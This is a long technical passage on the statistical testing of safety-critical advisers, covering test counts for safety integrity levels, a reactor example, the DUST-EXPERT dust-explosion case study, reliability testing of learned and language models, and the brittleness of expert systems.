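Suppose the adviser gives dangerously wrong advice with probability *p* in a dangerous situation picked at random. It gets one such situation right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent situations right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A company that wants confidence *C* that the true probability is below *p* needs a test so long that an adviser at the limit would have at most a 1 − *C* chance of passing:

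(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

For 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 0.01, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, so the company needs to run 299 tests without a failure.

| Claim: failure probability below | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (entry to SIL 1) | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 (entry to SIL 2) | 299 | 459 |
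| 0.001 (entry to SIL 3) | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0002 (reactor adviser) | 14,978 | 23,024 |
| 0.000002 (reactor adviser without the trip) | about 1.5 million | about 2.3 million |

At 95 per cent confidence, 3 divided by *p* is a good approximation. The 3,800 tests of DUST-EXPERT, described in the next section, are in the range of the third row.

The reactor has about ten dangerous situations a year, so collecting 15,000 of them would take 1,500 years. The company therefore needs a simulator to generate them. If a chemist judges one answer a minute, checking all 15,000 takes 250 hours, which is expensive but possible.

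The adviser also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is 0.0001, half the permitted value, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 14,978 tests without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, the true value must be about 0.000007. A company can reduce this problem by deciding in advance to accept one failure, but it then needs about 23,700 tests. It can't decide to allow the failure after seeing it, because that would make a bad adviser more likely to pass.

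### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent, the operational profile is accurate, the test oracle is always right and the system does not change. If any of these assumptions is false, the result can be worthless, however many tests the engineers run.

Successive readings within an upset resemble one another, so an adviser that handles the first correctly will probably handle the next. If a team simulates 50 upsets and counts 300 successive readings from each, it reaches 15,000 tests, but in the worst case only 50 are independent. Those 50 support a claimed failure rate of 0.058 instead of 0.0002. Each test should be a whole upset, followed until the vessel is safe. Butler and Finelli point out that a fault can corrupt a program's internal state and spoil a later output. At the reactor, only a test that follows the vessel as it cools would show the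 instruction "stop the feed" disappearing at 80 °C.

The profile is harder to get right. Suppose the testers draw their cases from plant records in which nobody identified scale. The original rules would have about an 85 per cent chance of passing 299 tests. If they passed, the company would claim a failure probability below 0.01 when the true figure was 0.0255. If the simulator also had a flow meter that never stuck, this kind of error would never cause a test failure, however many tests the company ran.

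Nuclear companies often chose test cases in a way that was sensible for finding faults but not suited to estimating a failure rate. In a survey for EPRI and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, SAIC collected data on 39 validations of nuclear software and found no standard for how many scenarios to run or which kinds. Developers chose scenarios because they were realistic and known to be difficult, often from about 20 standard accidents that plant owners must analyse anyway. Even if these scenarios were a random sample, 20 passes would support a claimed failure probability no lower than 0.14, which is too high for SIL 1. A system that passes hard cases may do better on ordinary ones, but Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knows how to measure the stress an environment places on software, so engineers can't convert a result from one environment into a failure rate for another.

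An oracle that misses half of the wrong answers doubles the number of tests needed, as long as it misses them at random. An oracle that tends to miss the same errors the adviser makes is worse. If the chemist who wrote R3 also marks the answers, they may approve "continue the feed" every time scale is the cause. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explain that faster computers now let engineers run very large numbers of tests on emulators, so doubts about the oracle and the test equipment may limit a claim more than the number of tests does.

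Project managers are most tempted to ignore the last assumption. If the adviser fails test 9,000 and an engineer corrects the rule, the first 8,999 results came from a different program. The correction may have introduced a worse fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The cautious course is to restart the count from zero.

Reliability growth models, a less drastic alternative, estimate a program's reliability from the lengthening intervals between failures as engineers remove faults. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had raised the estimate less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those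 that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries require much higher reliability than the reactor needs. Critical systems on civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini show that even this rate allows about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

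For a system that runs continuously, the failure-free test time required at confidence *C* is −ln(1 − *C*) divided by the failure rate. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95 per cent confidence therefore requires about three billion hours without failure. This would take one computer about 342,000 years, or 10,000 computers running in parallel about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined whether debugging could shorten the testing time. They took a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions and assumed that the trend would continue. Reaching a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour would require removing about 17 faults. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even if the program handled one input a minute in service and testers could run it a thousand times faster. Butler and Finelli published a journal version of the argument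 in 1993, the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's paper.

Both pairs argued that nobody could know software was this reliable until after very long use. Neither claimed that such software cannot exist. The 2011 article also corrects readers who thought the 1993 paper set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 0.0001. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. For a protection system simple enough to run quickly on an emulator, testing may be able to show a much lower failure probability than it could for a reactor adviser.

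### Adding evidence from outside the test

An obvious reply is that engineers never start from ignorance. They know who built the program, how, and what earlier versions did. Bayesian statistics gives them a way to combine that knowledge with test results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, the chance of running for a further *t* hours, after *t*₀ hours without failure, is:

((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ

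The numbers *a* and *b* represent the observer's belief before the test. With *a* = 1, this belief has the same effect as *b* extra hours of failure-free running. An observer with no prior belief (*b* = 0) who has seen 1,000 failure-free hours should give even odds on another 1,000. For even odds on a million failure-free hours after the same test, *b* must be 999,000, so almost all of the confidence comes from the prior belief.

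The method is more useful at the reactor. If earlier evidence justifies as much confidence as 10,000 failure-free tests, the company needs only about 5,000 new tests to reach the required 15,000. But it is difficult to show that the evidence justifies that much confidence. A good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance of success on the eleventh is (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92 per cent. The new product therefore has an 8 per cent chance of missing its requirement, even if the projects are alike.

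Another reply is to build several programs separately and let them vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether failures are independent, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers get the same ones wrong. Two chemists who learned that high temperature with normal flow means a bad sensor would each write a version of R3.

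A later approach, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, makes better use of a simple second system by separating the chance that a system fails from an assessor's uncertainty about that chance. Suppose one protection system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and a second is so simple that the assessor is 99 per cent sure it contains no fault at all. Even if a faulty second system failed whenever the first did, the probability of both failing on a demand would be only 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The assessor doesn't need to know the second system's failure rate. But the 99 per cent is a judgement that no feasible test can confirm, and the multiplication gives too low a probability if the assessor's confidence in both systems rests on the same mistaken belief about the plant.

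Some practitioners refuse to assign failure probabilities to design faults and prefer to require good practice. Littlewood and Strigini object that this leaves no way to decide which practices give enough assurance. Their case is strong for an adviser with a target failure probability of 0.0002, because the company can run the tests needed to check it.

### Testing a learned model

The formula uses only inputs and outputs, so it applies to a learned model as well as to rules. Nabney, Paven and colleagues concluded in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, a project by Aston University and the assessment company Lloyd's Register, that neural networks have to be assessed statistically because people can't read much from a network's weights. They thought this might even be an advantage, since safety cases usually limit the probability of failure.

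One of the assessors' case studies was Questar, a network that tracked sleep from recordings of brain activity. Its developers had tested it on 7,200 samples, which the assessors called commendably thorough. But Questar scored sleep second by second, and neighbouring seconds of one person's sleep are far from independent. The assessors also found that nobody knew how a different type of recorder would affect the results, and that the network tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness. Testing on more data from the old recorders would not reveal either problem.

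Data can also change after the test. Suppose a learned reactor adviser exactly meets its target failure probability of 0.0002, and the plant then switches to a new supplier of raw material. If 1 per cent of dangerous situations now involve behaviour absent from the training data, and the model is wrong in 5 per cent of those, the failure probability rises to 0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0007, more than three times the target. Rules can also become out of date, but a chemist can read a rule and judge whether it still holds for the new material. A later section covers methods that detect unfamiliar inputs.

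### Testing a language model

The formula still holds when a language model's answers to the same question vary, provided the testers use the settings that operators will use and ask about each case once. The probability *p* then covers both the choice of case and the variation in the model's answers.

Repeating a test case provides less evidence than running a new one. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, runs each of its test tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the reactor assistant behaves like this, running 3,000 cases five times each is equivalent to fewer than 15,000 tests. For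 cases that it always gets wrong, it is equivalent to only 3,000, which is enough to support a claimed failure rate of 0.001.

A more basic problem is that the supplier updates the model every quarter. A plant with ten dangerous situations a year meets two or three of them between updates, so it never accumulates much experience with any one version. The company could ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available. Otherwise it has to repeat the 15,000 tests after each update or find an argument that the old results still apply. Engineers make that argument for small changes to machines whose parts interact in known ways, but retraining may change any of a model's answers.

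Marking 15,000 answers by hand four times a year takes 1,000 hours, so companies will want a second language model to do it. This grader is an imperfect oracle, so the company has to measure its errors. Suppose it flags 2 per cent of good answers, which leaves people about 300 false alarms to review in each round. Suppose also that it catches 40 of 50 dangerous answers planted in a trial. Its measured catch rate is 80 per cent, but with only 50 examples the true rate could plausibly be 68 per cent. The company then needs 14,978 ÷ 0.68, or about 22,000 tests. Because the catch rate and the test result could each be misleading, the combined confidence may be only 90 per cent.

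Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. A grader trained on much the same text as the assistant may be as likely as the assistant to accept a faulty sensor as the explanation. For temperature and flow, the company can avoid some of this problem by using the simulator to determine whether "stop" was the right answer, so that the grader checks only the assistant's explanation.

### Success rates for current models

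Published success rates for language models are still far from these targets. One firm in HSE's 2025 survey put the accuracy of GPT-4's safety documents above 90 per cent. Finding five faulty documents in a random sample of 100 would not quite establish that figure at 95 per cent confidence. If every inaccuracy were dangerous, 90 per cent accuracy would correspond to a failure probability of 0.1, the highest that SIL 1 allows.

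METR's main measure, the time horizon, uses lower success rates. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. METR also gives an 80 per cent horizon. The failure probabilities are therefore 0.5 and 0.2, and neither reaches SIL 1. This comparison somewhat understates the models' safety, because a failed task isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that stops and reports the failure to the operator has failed more safely than one that recommends feeding a hot vessel.

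The tasks are also unlike those at a plant. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. METR also found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic.

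In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data on its own work that the 80 per cent horizon for real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam is a commentator, and research at OpenAI is no more like running a reactor than METR's tasks are, but the gap he describes is what one would expect when the test and the work have different operational profiles.

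METR says it does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. By the test formula, a perfect score on all 228 would support a claim of about 98.7 per cent success, while a perfect score on the 31 long tasks would support only about 91 per cent, just inside the SIL 1 range.

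One can still extrapolate METR's curve to higher success rates. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, about the longest METR thought its task suite could measure in May 2026, and an 80 per cent horizon a fifth as long. On the logistic curve that METR fits, the odds of success then quadruple each time the task becomes five times shorter, as they do from 1:1 at 16 hours to 4:1 at 3.2 hours.

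| Success rate | Failure probability | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.2 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% (entry to SIL 1) | 0.1 | 75 minutes |
| 99% (entry to SIL 2) | 0.01 | 5 minutes |
| 99.98% (reactor adviser) | 0.0002 | 3 seconds |

The lower rows are rough estimates at best. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A smooth curve through that range could therefore be far too high or far too low.

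METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at lower rates. If the 3-second horizon doubled every four months, it would reach five minutes in a little over two years, which is perhaps long enough to cover an operator's decision about a hot vessel. The company would still need its 15,000 tests to show that the model had reached that horizon.

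## A complete case, the dust explosion adviser of the UK safety regulator

The reactor adviser is invented, but DUST-EXPERT, HSE's program on dust explosions, went through most of the same steps, and its developers published the results. A dust explosion happens when a cloud of fine particles, such as flour, sugar or wood dust, ignites. An explosion vent is a weak panel in a vessel that opens early in an explosion. If the vent is too small, the vessel may burst.

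### From prototype to specification

HSE began with a feasibility study at the end of the 1980s. *A Feasibility Study into the Use of Expert Systems for Explosion Relief*, by Santon, Postill and colleagues, describes a first prototype that needed more than 400 rules for five methods of sizing a vent. Adding a method required understanding both the code and the commercial software beneath it. The team recommended starting again in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, so that an expert could enter each method as a formula with the limits on its use.

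About 30 companies sponsored the Prolog version, which took two years. HSE refused to release it because it lacked formal quality assurance. According to Fergus and colleagues, the contractors had written it largely without a formal specification and had kept few records, so a reviewer had no agreed statement of what the program should do. HSE considered everything from abandoning the work to repeating all of it, and chose to repeat it.

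The new specification was 400 pages long and took another two years. HSE thought nobody had clearly owned the earlier program, so it gave a project board full responsibility for the technical content and the contractor. Using the unreleased version had taught the specialists what to specify. They concluded that an adequate specification requires at least one prototype and probably two.

Developers who told Rushby that nobody can specify expertise in advance were therefore partly right. HSE did specify it, but only after trying twice to program it, and in a subject with published equations on which experts mostly agreed.

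### Two accounts of the integrity level

Adelard, a British software safety company, wrote the released version. HSE and Adelard both said it met SIL 2 but disagreed about whether it had to.

According to HSE, a wrong calculation added little to the overall risk of a dangerous explosion, so SIL 1 was sufficient. Fergus and colleagues describe the SIL 2 methods as a margin above that minimum. Clement and colleagues, who worked at Adelard, started from explosion statistics and assumed that failed vents caused one death per 100,000 workers a year. They concluded that the vent was at SIL 1 and that the program, as one possible cause of a failed vent, should be at SIL 2.

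Adelard's reasoning is easier to defend. Suppose a vent is allowed to fail in one explosion in 50, which is in the SIL 1 band. Corrosion, blockages and bad installation will account for most of those failures. If only a tenth of them are allowed to come from wrong sizes, the program can give a dangerously small vent in at most one design in 500, which is in the SIL 2 band. The program also sizes vents for many plants, so a single fault could weaken the protection at all of them.

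Those figures are invented, but the real target was similar. *The formal development of a Windows interface* (Clement, 1999) calculates that plant designed with DUST-EXPERT would be safer than the UK average if fewer than one calculation in 700 led to a dangerous error. A dangerous error meant a vent perhaps 10 per cent or more too small, but still large enough to look plausible. A crash did not count as dangerous, nor did an answer of 1 mm², which a user would probably question.

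### One vent calculation

Vadera, Meziane and Huang, in *Experience with mural in Formalising Dust-Expert*, give an example of a method from the earlier Prolog version. It calculates the vent area *A*:

*A* = *a* × *V*^(2/3) × *K*^*b* × *P*^*c*

*a* = 0.000571 × e^(2*s*)

*b* = 0.978 × e^(−0.105*s*)

*c* = −0.687 × e^(0.226*s*)

*V* is the volume of the vessel in cubic metres and *K* measures how violently the dust explodes. *P* is the highest pressure the vented explosion should reach and *s* is the pressure at which the vent opens, both in bar above atmospheric pressure. For a 10 m³ vessel with *K* = 150, *P* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.1, the vent needs an area of 0.79 m².

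The method works only if *P* is no more than 2 bar, *s* is between 0.1 and 0.4 bar, and *P* is at least 0.1 bar above *s*. An engineer who reads 40 kilopascals on a drawing and types 40 instead of 0.4 gets no answer, and the program can show which limit the input violated. The released version had similar limits.

A wrong value inside the limits is more dangerous, because the result looks reasonable and the user would have no reason to question it. If *K* should be 150 but the engineer enters 120, the calculated area is 0.63 m² instead of 0.79 m², about 19 per cent too small. By the same formula, an explosion would then reach about 0.54 bar in a vessel designed for 0.4 bar.

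### Six safety claims

Adelard organised its safety case around six claims about the program, which it supported with design features as well as tests.

| Claim | Meaning | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The program does what its specification requires | Tests and hand proofs |
| Accuracy | Rounding and unstable calculations do not spoil results | Interval arithmetic; checks of the stored data |
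| Security | Nobody can change methods or data by malice or accident | Password-protected parts of the database |
| Modifiability | Maintenance is unlikely to introduce errors | Interval arithmetic, which also covers new methods |
| Fail safety | Failures are unlikely to go unnoticed | Printed log; values redrawn on the screen |
| Usability | Users find it hard to make errors | Trials of a dummy version of the screens |

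With interval arithmetic, the program runs each calculation with three values of every variable: the actual value, one slightly lower and one slightly higher. If the results differ by more than 3 per cent of the answer, the screen shows the range as well. Suppose the engineer knows *P* only to the nearest 0.01 bar and everything else exactly. A value of 0.39 gives 0.80 m² and 0.41 gives 0.77 m², a difference of about 3.5 per cent, so the user would see the range. The method warns the user when small changes in the input matter, but not when the formula is wrong, because all three results would be wrong.

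For fail safety, Adelard made parts of the program reveal one another's errors. A number appears in red while the user is typing it. When the user moves on, the program stores the value, then redraws every value on the screen in green from its stored copies. If it had stored 120 after the user typed 150, the user would see the number change. A printed log, which does not depend on the screen software, records each method, each result and the source of each input. HSE's *Dust-expert [tm]*, an August 1997 circular to its inspectors, says an inspector can also use the log years later to check whether a plant still operates within its design limits.

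### A model that engineers could run

Before writing the program, Adelard turned the specification into about 12,000 lines of VDM, a mathematical notation for describing what software must do. This exposed ambiguities that English can hide. Engineers could also run much of the VDM model to see how the specified system would behave.

Unusually, the model covered the screens as well as the calculations. Some calculations had subsidiary calculations in windows up to five levels deep, and a change in one window could affect the others. Adelard therefore specified that the values on the screen must match those stored in the program after every user action. If a user changes the vessel's volume, the old vent area no longer matches the inputs beside it. According to Clement, the program then marks the old result as invalid and greys it out.

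Adelard also carried out a HAZOP on the model. In such a study, applying the guide word *late* to the displayed result identifies the same hazard, where an old answer appears beside new inputs. A team can do this analysis before anyone has written code, when changes are easier to make. Adelard's engineers also proved a sample of safety properties by hand. They did not attempt a full formal proof, which neither IEC 61508 nor the British defence standard they followed required at SIL 2.

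Translating the model into Prolog was the weak point. HSE's paper describes an automatic translation with some tuning by hand, whereas the developers, Clement and colleagues, describe a fully manual translation with reviews and call it probably the most error-prone step. The fault record supports the developers' account. About half of the faults were in the Prolog, and half of those came from mistranslation. In one case, a comparison between an empty value and a number was false in VDM, but the obvious Prolog equivalent failed because Prolog expected two numbers.

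### Errors in the data and the code

The dust database held about 1,100 records with 16 values each, or about 17,600 in all. HSE checked it before giving it to Adelard, which then printed it in the layout of the source book, compared the two by hand and found some 70 errors, about one in every 250 values. Most were single wrong digits, which can turn a *K* of 150 into 120, or values in the wrong column.

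After the corrections, Adelard printed the data again, compared them with the marked-up copy and found no more errors. From this, Clement and colleagues claim an error rate lower than one in 17,600. The second comparison could confirm only the marked corrections, so it doesn't justify that claim. If the first check caught 95 per cent of the errors, about four remained.

Adelard did not check the smaller database of construction materials, reasoning that HSE would have noticed any errors in so few values. This was a weak argument, because HSE's check of the dust data had missed about 70 errors. The materials data can also affect the vent calculation, because the program uses them to estimate a vessel's strength, which the user can pass to the calculation as *P*.

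The finished program had 15,820 lines of Prolog and 17,554 lines of C++, which was used for the screens. At the end of testing, Adelard knew of 31 faults in these 33,374 lines, just under one per thousand. The only one even remotely related to safety was a translation error that let users bypass the password on protected parts of the database. None produced an invalid answer. Clement reports about ten more faults in the first year of use, which would raise the density to about 1.2 per thousand lines, although the developers' other paper still gives it as just under one.

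The two sets of errors are not directly comparable, since most faults in code don't affect any vent size. But it makes sense for a company with limited time for checking to start with the data. Checking 17,600 numbers against a book is tedious but needs no special skill, and here it removed errors that could have led directly to undersized vents.

### What 3,800 passed tests show

Adelard generated 3,800 test calculations by computer, and the program passed them all. Of these, 2,400 came from the basic group, which HSE expected from experience to be used most. Another 200 came from each of seven specialised groups, for cases such as elongated vessels and fluid bed dryers.

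The developers explained the number of tests informally. They wanted no more than one error in a little under 1,000 calculations, and wrote that 1,000 passed tests would give 50 per cent confidence and 3,500 would give 95 per cent. For a failure probability of 0.001, the standard formula from the previous section gives lower figures for the same confidence levels, 693 and 2,995.

The figure of 1,000 may come from Littlewood and Strigini, whom the developers cite. They give even odds of another 1,000 passes after the first 1,000, but this is a prediction about future calculations, not 50 per cent confidence in a failure rate. The figure of 3,500 can't come from the same reasoning, which would require 19,000 passes for a 95 per cent chance of another 1,000. Clement gives 2,300 tests for 90 per cent confidence in the target of one in 700, but the standard formula requires only 1,611. All these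 figures are cautious, so they do not weaken the case for the program as a whole.

HSE's paper instead reports around 10,000 tests and 99 per cent confidence. Adelard's total is much lower, even including the roughly 1,000 tests that its engineers and HSE chose individually. The Adelard figure is better to use because the company breaks it down by group and explains how it made the tests.

The breakdown reveals a problem that the total hides.

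| Calculations | Passed tests | Highest failure probability consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, in the tested mix | 3,800 | 0.0008 (1 in 1,270) |
| Basic group | 2,400 | 0.00125 (1 in 800) |
| Each specialised group | 200 | 0.015 (1 in 67) |

The first row applies to a user whose work resembles the tests, with 63 per cent of calculations in the basic group and about 5 per cent in each of the others. An engineer who designs only fluid bed dryers relies on the last row. If the dryer calculations gave a dangerous answer one time in 100, they would still have a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of passing all 200 tests. Over the tested mix, they would add only about 0.0005 to the failure probability, so the program could meet its overall target while one dryer in 100 had a dangerously small vent.

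A probability of 0.015 is in the SIL 1 band, so the disagreement between HSE and Adelard over the required SIL matters. If SIL 1 is enough, as HSE said, the tests alone support the specialised groups. If the program needs SIL 2, the tests support only the basic group, and the case for the specialised groups depends on the model, the reviews and the proofs. The specialised groups share most of their code with the basic group, so the basic group's pass is some evidence for them too, but not for their own formulas and limits.

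IEC 61508 has a stricter table in an advisory annex, which *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces. At 95 per cent confidence, the table gives 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 3,000 for SIL 2, which correspond to the most demanding end of each band. By that count, the 3,800 tests together are enough for SIL 2, but the basic group alone falls short of SIL 2 and each specialised group falls short of SIL 1.

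The choice of inputs adds more doubt, because Adelard treated every value in an input's permitted range as equally likely, although it knew HSE had made some ranges unrealistically wide. If only half of the range were realistic for each of four inputs, only a sixteenth of the 2,400 basic tests, or 150, would describe a vessel that somebody might build. The other tests could still reveal a fault such as a wrong exponent in the vent formula, which would spoil nearly every answer. They are less useful for finding a fault that affects only a narrow range of values, such as those around the point where the program switches from one fitted curve to another.

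Testing also showed that a counter overflowed and crashed the program after about 160 calculation windows had been opened in one session. Daniels and Tudor use a similar example to argue against statistical testing. A program with a counter that overflows on run 65,536 will pass 65,535 tests and fail the next. Such a program violates a condition given in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, that every run must start from the same state. Adelard's crash was not dangerous because it gave no answer, but a counter that corrupted a result would have been. A user can reduce this risk by restarting the program before each design, which is less drastic than abandoning statistical testing.

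### An oracle with the same ancestor

The VDM model was the test oracle. A script ran each case through both the finished program and the model, then compared the answers. This made thousands of tests practical, but the program was partly translated from the model, so an error in the model could appear in both.

Adelard ran the program and the oracle on different processors and operating systems, with different arithmetic libraries. This helps to expose faults in a chip or a library, but not a mistake in the model. If somebody had written 0.928 instead of 0.978 in the formula for *b* before the translation, the program and the oracle would have agreed on an area 22 per cent too small for the 10 m³ vessel, and every test would have passed.

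Something like this happened in two tests, where the program gave a negative answer that the oracle had predicted. Clement and colleagues attribute this to a poor choice of limits on the calculation methods. They count both tests as passes, which is correct when checking whether the program follows its model, but the tests are failures when checking whether it gives safe advice. A user would notice a negative answer, but the same kind of mistake could produce a positive answer that was slightly too small. If both tests were counted as failures, 3,800 tests would support an upper limit of about 0.0017 on the failure probability at 95 per cent confidence, which just misses the target of one in 700.

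The hand-picked tests covered part of this gap, because the developers took the expected answers for some of them from a separate C program, the earlier Salford version or a desk calculator. A few hundred tests of this kind in each specialised group would have strengthened the safety case more than thousands of extra tests against the same model.

### Repeating the work for a language model

A company might build a design assistant that lets an engineer describe a plant in ordinary words. A language model would pick the calculation method, extract the numbers and send them to a conventional calculation program like DUST-EXPERT's. The company could reuse much of what Adelard did. The target of one dangerous error in 700 would still apply, because it comes from the risk of explosions and not from the software. The company could check stored data against the source book, and the calculation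 program could enforce its limits and run each case three times to find the range. The log should record the numbers that the calculation program received, since the language model's summary of them might be wrong.

The company would then have to test how reliably the model turns words into numbers. If the model misread one value in 1,000 and each design needed four values, about 0.4 per cent of designs would have a wrong input. If half of those errors made the vent too small to be safe, one design in 500 would be dangerous, which would miss the target even if the calculation program were perfect. Displaying the four values for the engineer to confirm would help, as the green numbers did.

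For this step, the company can have a better oracle than Adelard's. Testers start with known numbers, have engineers write descriptions around them, and check whether the same numbers reach the calculation program. But Adelard could generate thousands of cases by drawing numbers from a range, and there is no equivalent range of sentences to draw from. Each test should also begin a new conversation, because earlier messages are stored state and may affect the answer. For the results to apply to engineers' own use of the assistant, they would also have to begin a new conversation for each case.

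The formal model is the part the company can't repeat. Nobody has an exact rule for deciding whether "fine sawdust, a bit damp" matches a particular record in the dust database. Fergus and colleagues left that judgement to the user, partly because they doubted that experts would agree. If the language model chooses the record instead, engineers have no specification from which to derive an oracle or prove that the choice is safe. They can only ask experts to judge a sample of its choices, and some of the experts will disagree.

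Engineers can still specify a few things exactly, such as that the assistant must never display a vent area that the calculation program did not produce. They could also let a limited group of specialists use the assistant and record their questions, as HSE did with the unreleased Prolog version. Where the specialists agree on the answers to common questions, engineers can write those answers into a specification and move that part of the work into conventional software.

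## Recognising cases outside what the system knows

The team that studied the example reactor found that scale on the jacket could mislead the adviser, and rewrote R3 to prevent this. Nobody on the team considered the stirrer, which mixes the vessel's contents so that heat can reach the jacket wall.

### A stopped stirrer

Suppose the stirrer's shaft breaks during a feed while the cooling water flows normally. The liquid beside the wall cools, but the middle of the vessel stays hot. The temperature sensor there reads 86 °C, and the reading is rising by 0.8 °C a minute. Under the original rules, R1 does not fire because the flow is normal, and R4 does not fire because the rise is too slow. R2 diagnoses a sensor fault, and R3 continues the feed.

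Each rule was reasonable in the cases its author had in mind. The chemist who supplied R2 had always worked with a turning stirrer and a clean jacket. Under those conditions, normal water flow meant normal cooling, so a high reading usually came from a bad sensor. The stirrer had always been turning, so nobody wrote "provided the stirrer is turning" into the rule.

The revised R3 is safer but can fail in the same way. It stops the feed until a second sensor confirms that the vessel is cool. In an unmixed vessel, a second sensor near the wall might read 60 °C while the middle is at 86 °C, and the adviser would then recommend feeding again. The trip's sensor could be in the same cool layer. The new feed may also collect in a layer that hardly reacts until someone restarts the stirrer, and then reacts all at once.

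### What brittleness means

This is an example of brittleness, a sharp fall in the quality of answers just outside the cases a system was built for. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) uses the word "brittle" for expert systems that are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually cannot recognise their own limits.

McCarthy's examples come from MYCIN, the adviser on treating infections. When a user entered a bacterium that was not in its knowledge base, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but safe. When a user entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. MYCIN's knowledge base covered bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics but did not represent death, just as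 the reactor's rules do not represent a stirrer. McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too, so the program was usable only by people who had the knowledge it lacked.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's definition and named brittleness and the labour required as the two major limits on building large software. A year later, John Holland and colleagues called brittleness characteristic of most expert systems, in a book passage that Bull and Kovacs quote in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*. Brittleness was hard to remove because, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) pointed out, expert systems often owed their success to a narrow focus.

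Brittleness is easy to confuse with other problems that need different remedies.

| Problem | Example at the reactor | What the display shows | How engineers can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding fault | A programmer types 90 °C instead of 80 °C for "high" | Advice that differs from the written rules | Compare the program with the rules |
| Missing rule | The flow meter sends no reading | Nothing | Build a decision table |
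| Plain uncertainty | A high reading with normal flow meant a bad sensor in nine of ten past cases | "Sensor suspect, 90 per cent" | Count past cases |
| Brittleness | The stirrer has stopped | The same advice, with the same confidence, as in a familiar case | Ask what each rule takes for granted |

The rule "if the stirrer has stopped, stop the feed" would fix the stirrer case, but a program checking the decision table would not report it missing, because the table has no column for the stirrer. MYCIN attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses, but attaching a probability to R2 does not help here. The 90 per cent comes from batches in which the stirrer worked, and the display would show the same figure when the stirrer had stopped.

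### Limits, models and common sense

The simplest remedy is to state a range for each input and refuse to answer outside it, as DUST-EXPERT did. This would not catch the stopped stirrer, because all the readings are within their usual ranges. Kurd and Kelly classify an input to a neural network as a fault if it lies outside the specified set, and require the network to detect and suppress such inputs or stay safe. The stirrer case contains no input fault by their definition.

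Engineers could instead list what each rule assumes and find a signal for each assumption. R2 assumes that the stirrer is turning. A signal showing that the motor is running would miss a broken shaft, so they would have to measure the motor's power, which falls when the motor is not pushing liquid.

Another remedy is to back the rules with a model of the physical process. Rushby called rules of thumb "surface knowledge" and the laws and principles of a machine "deep knowledge", and noted that deep knowledge is available for machines because people designed them. For the reactor, the relevant principle is that the heat released must either leave in the water or warm the vessel.

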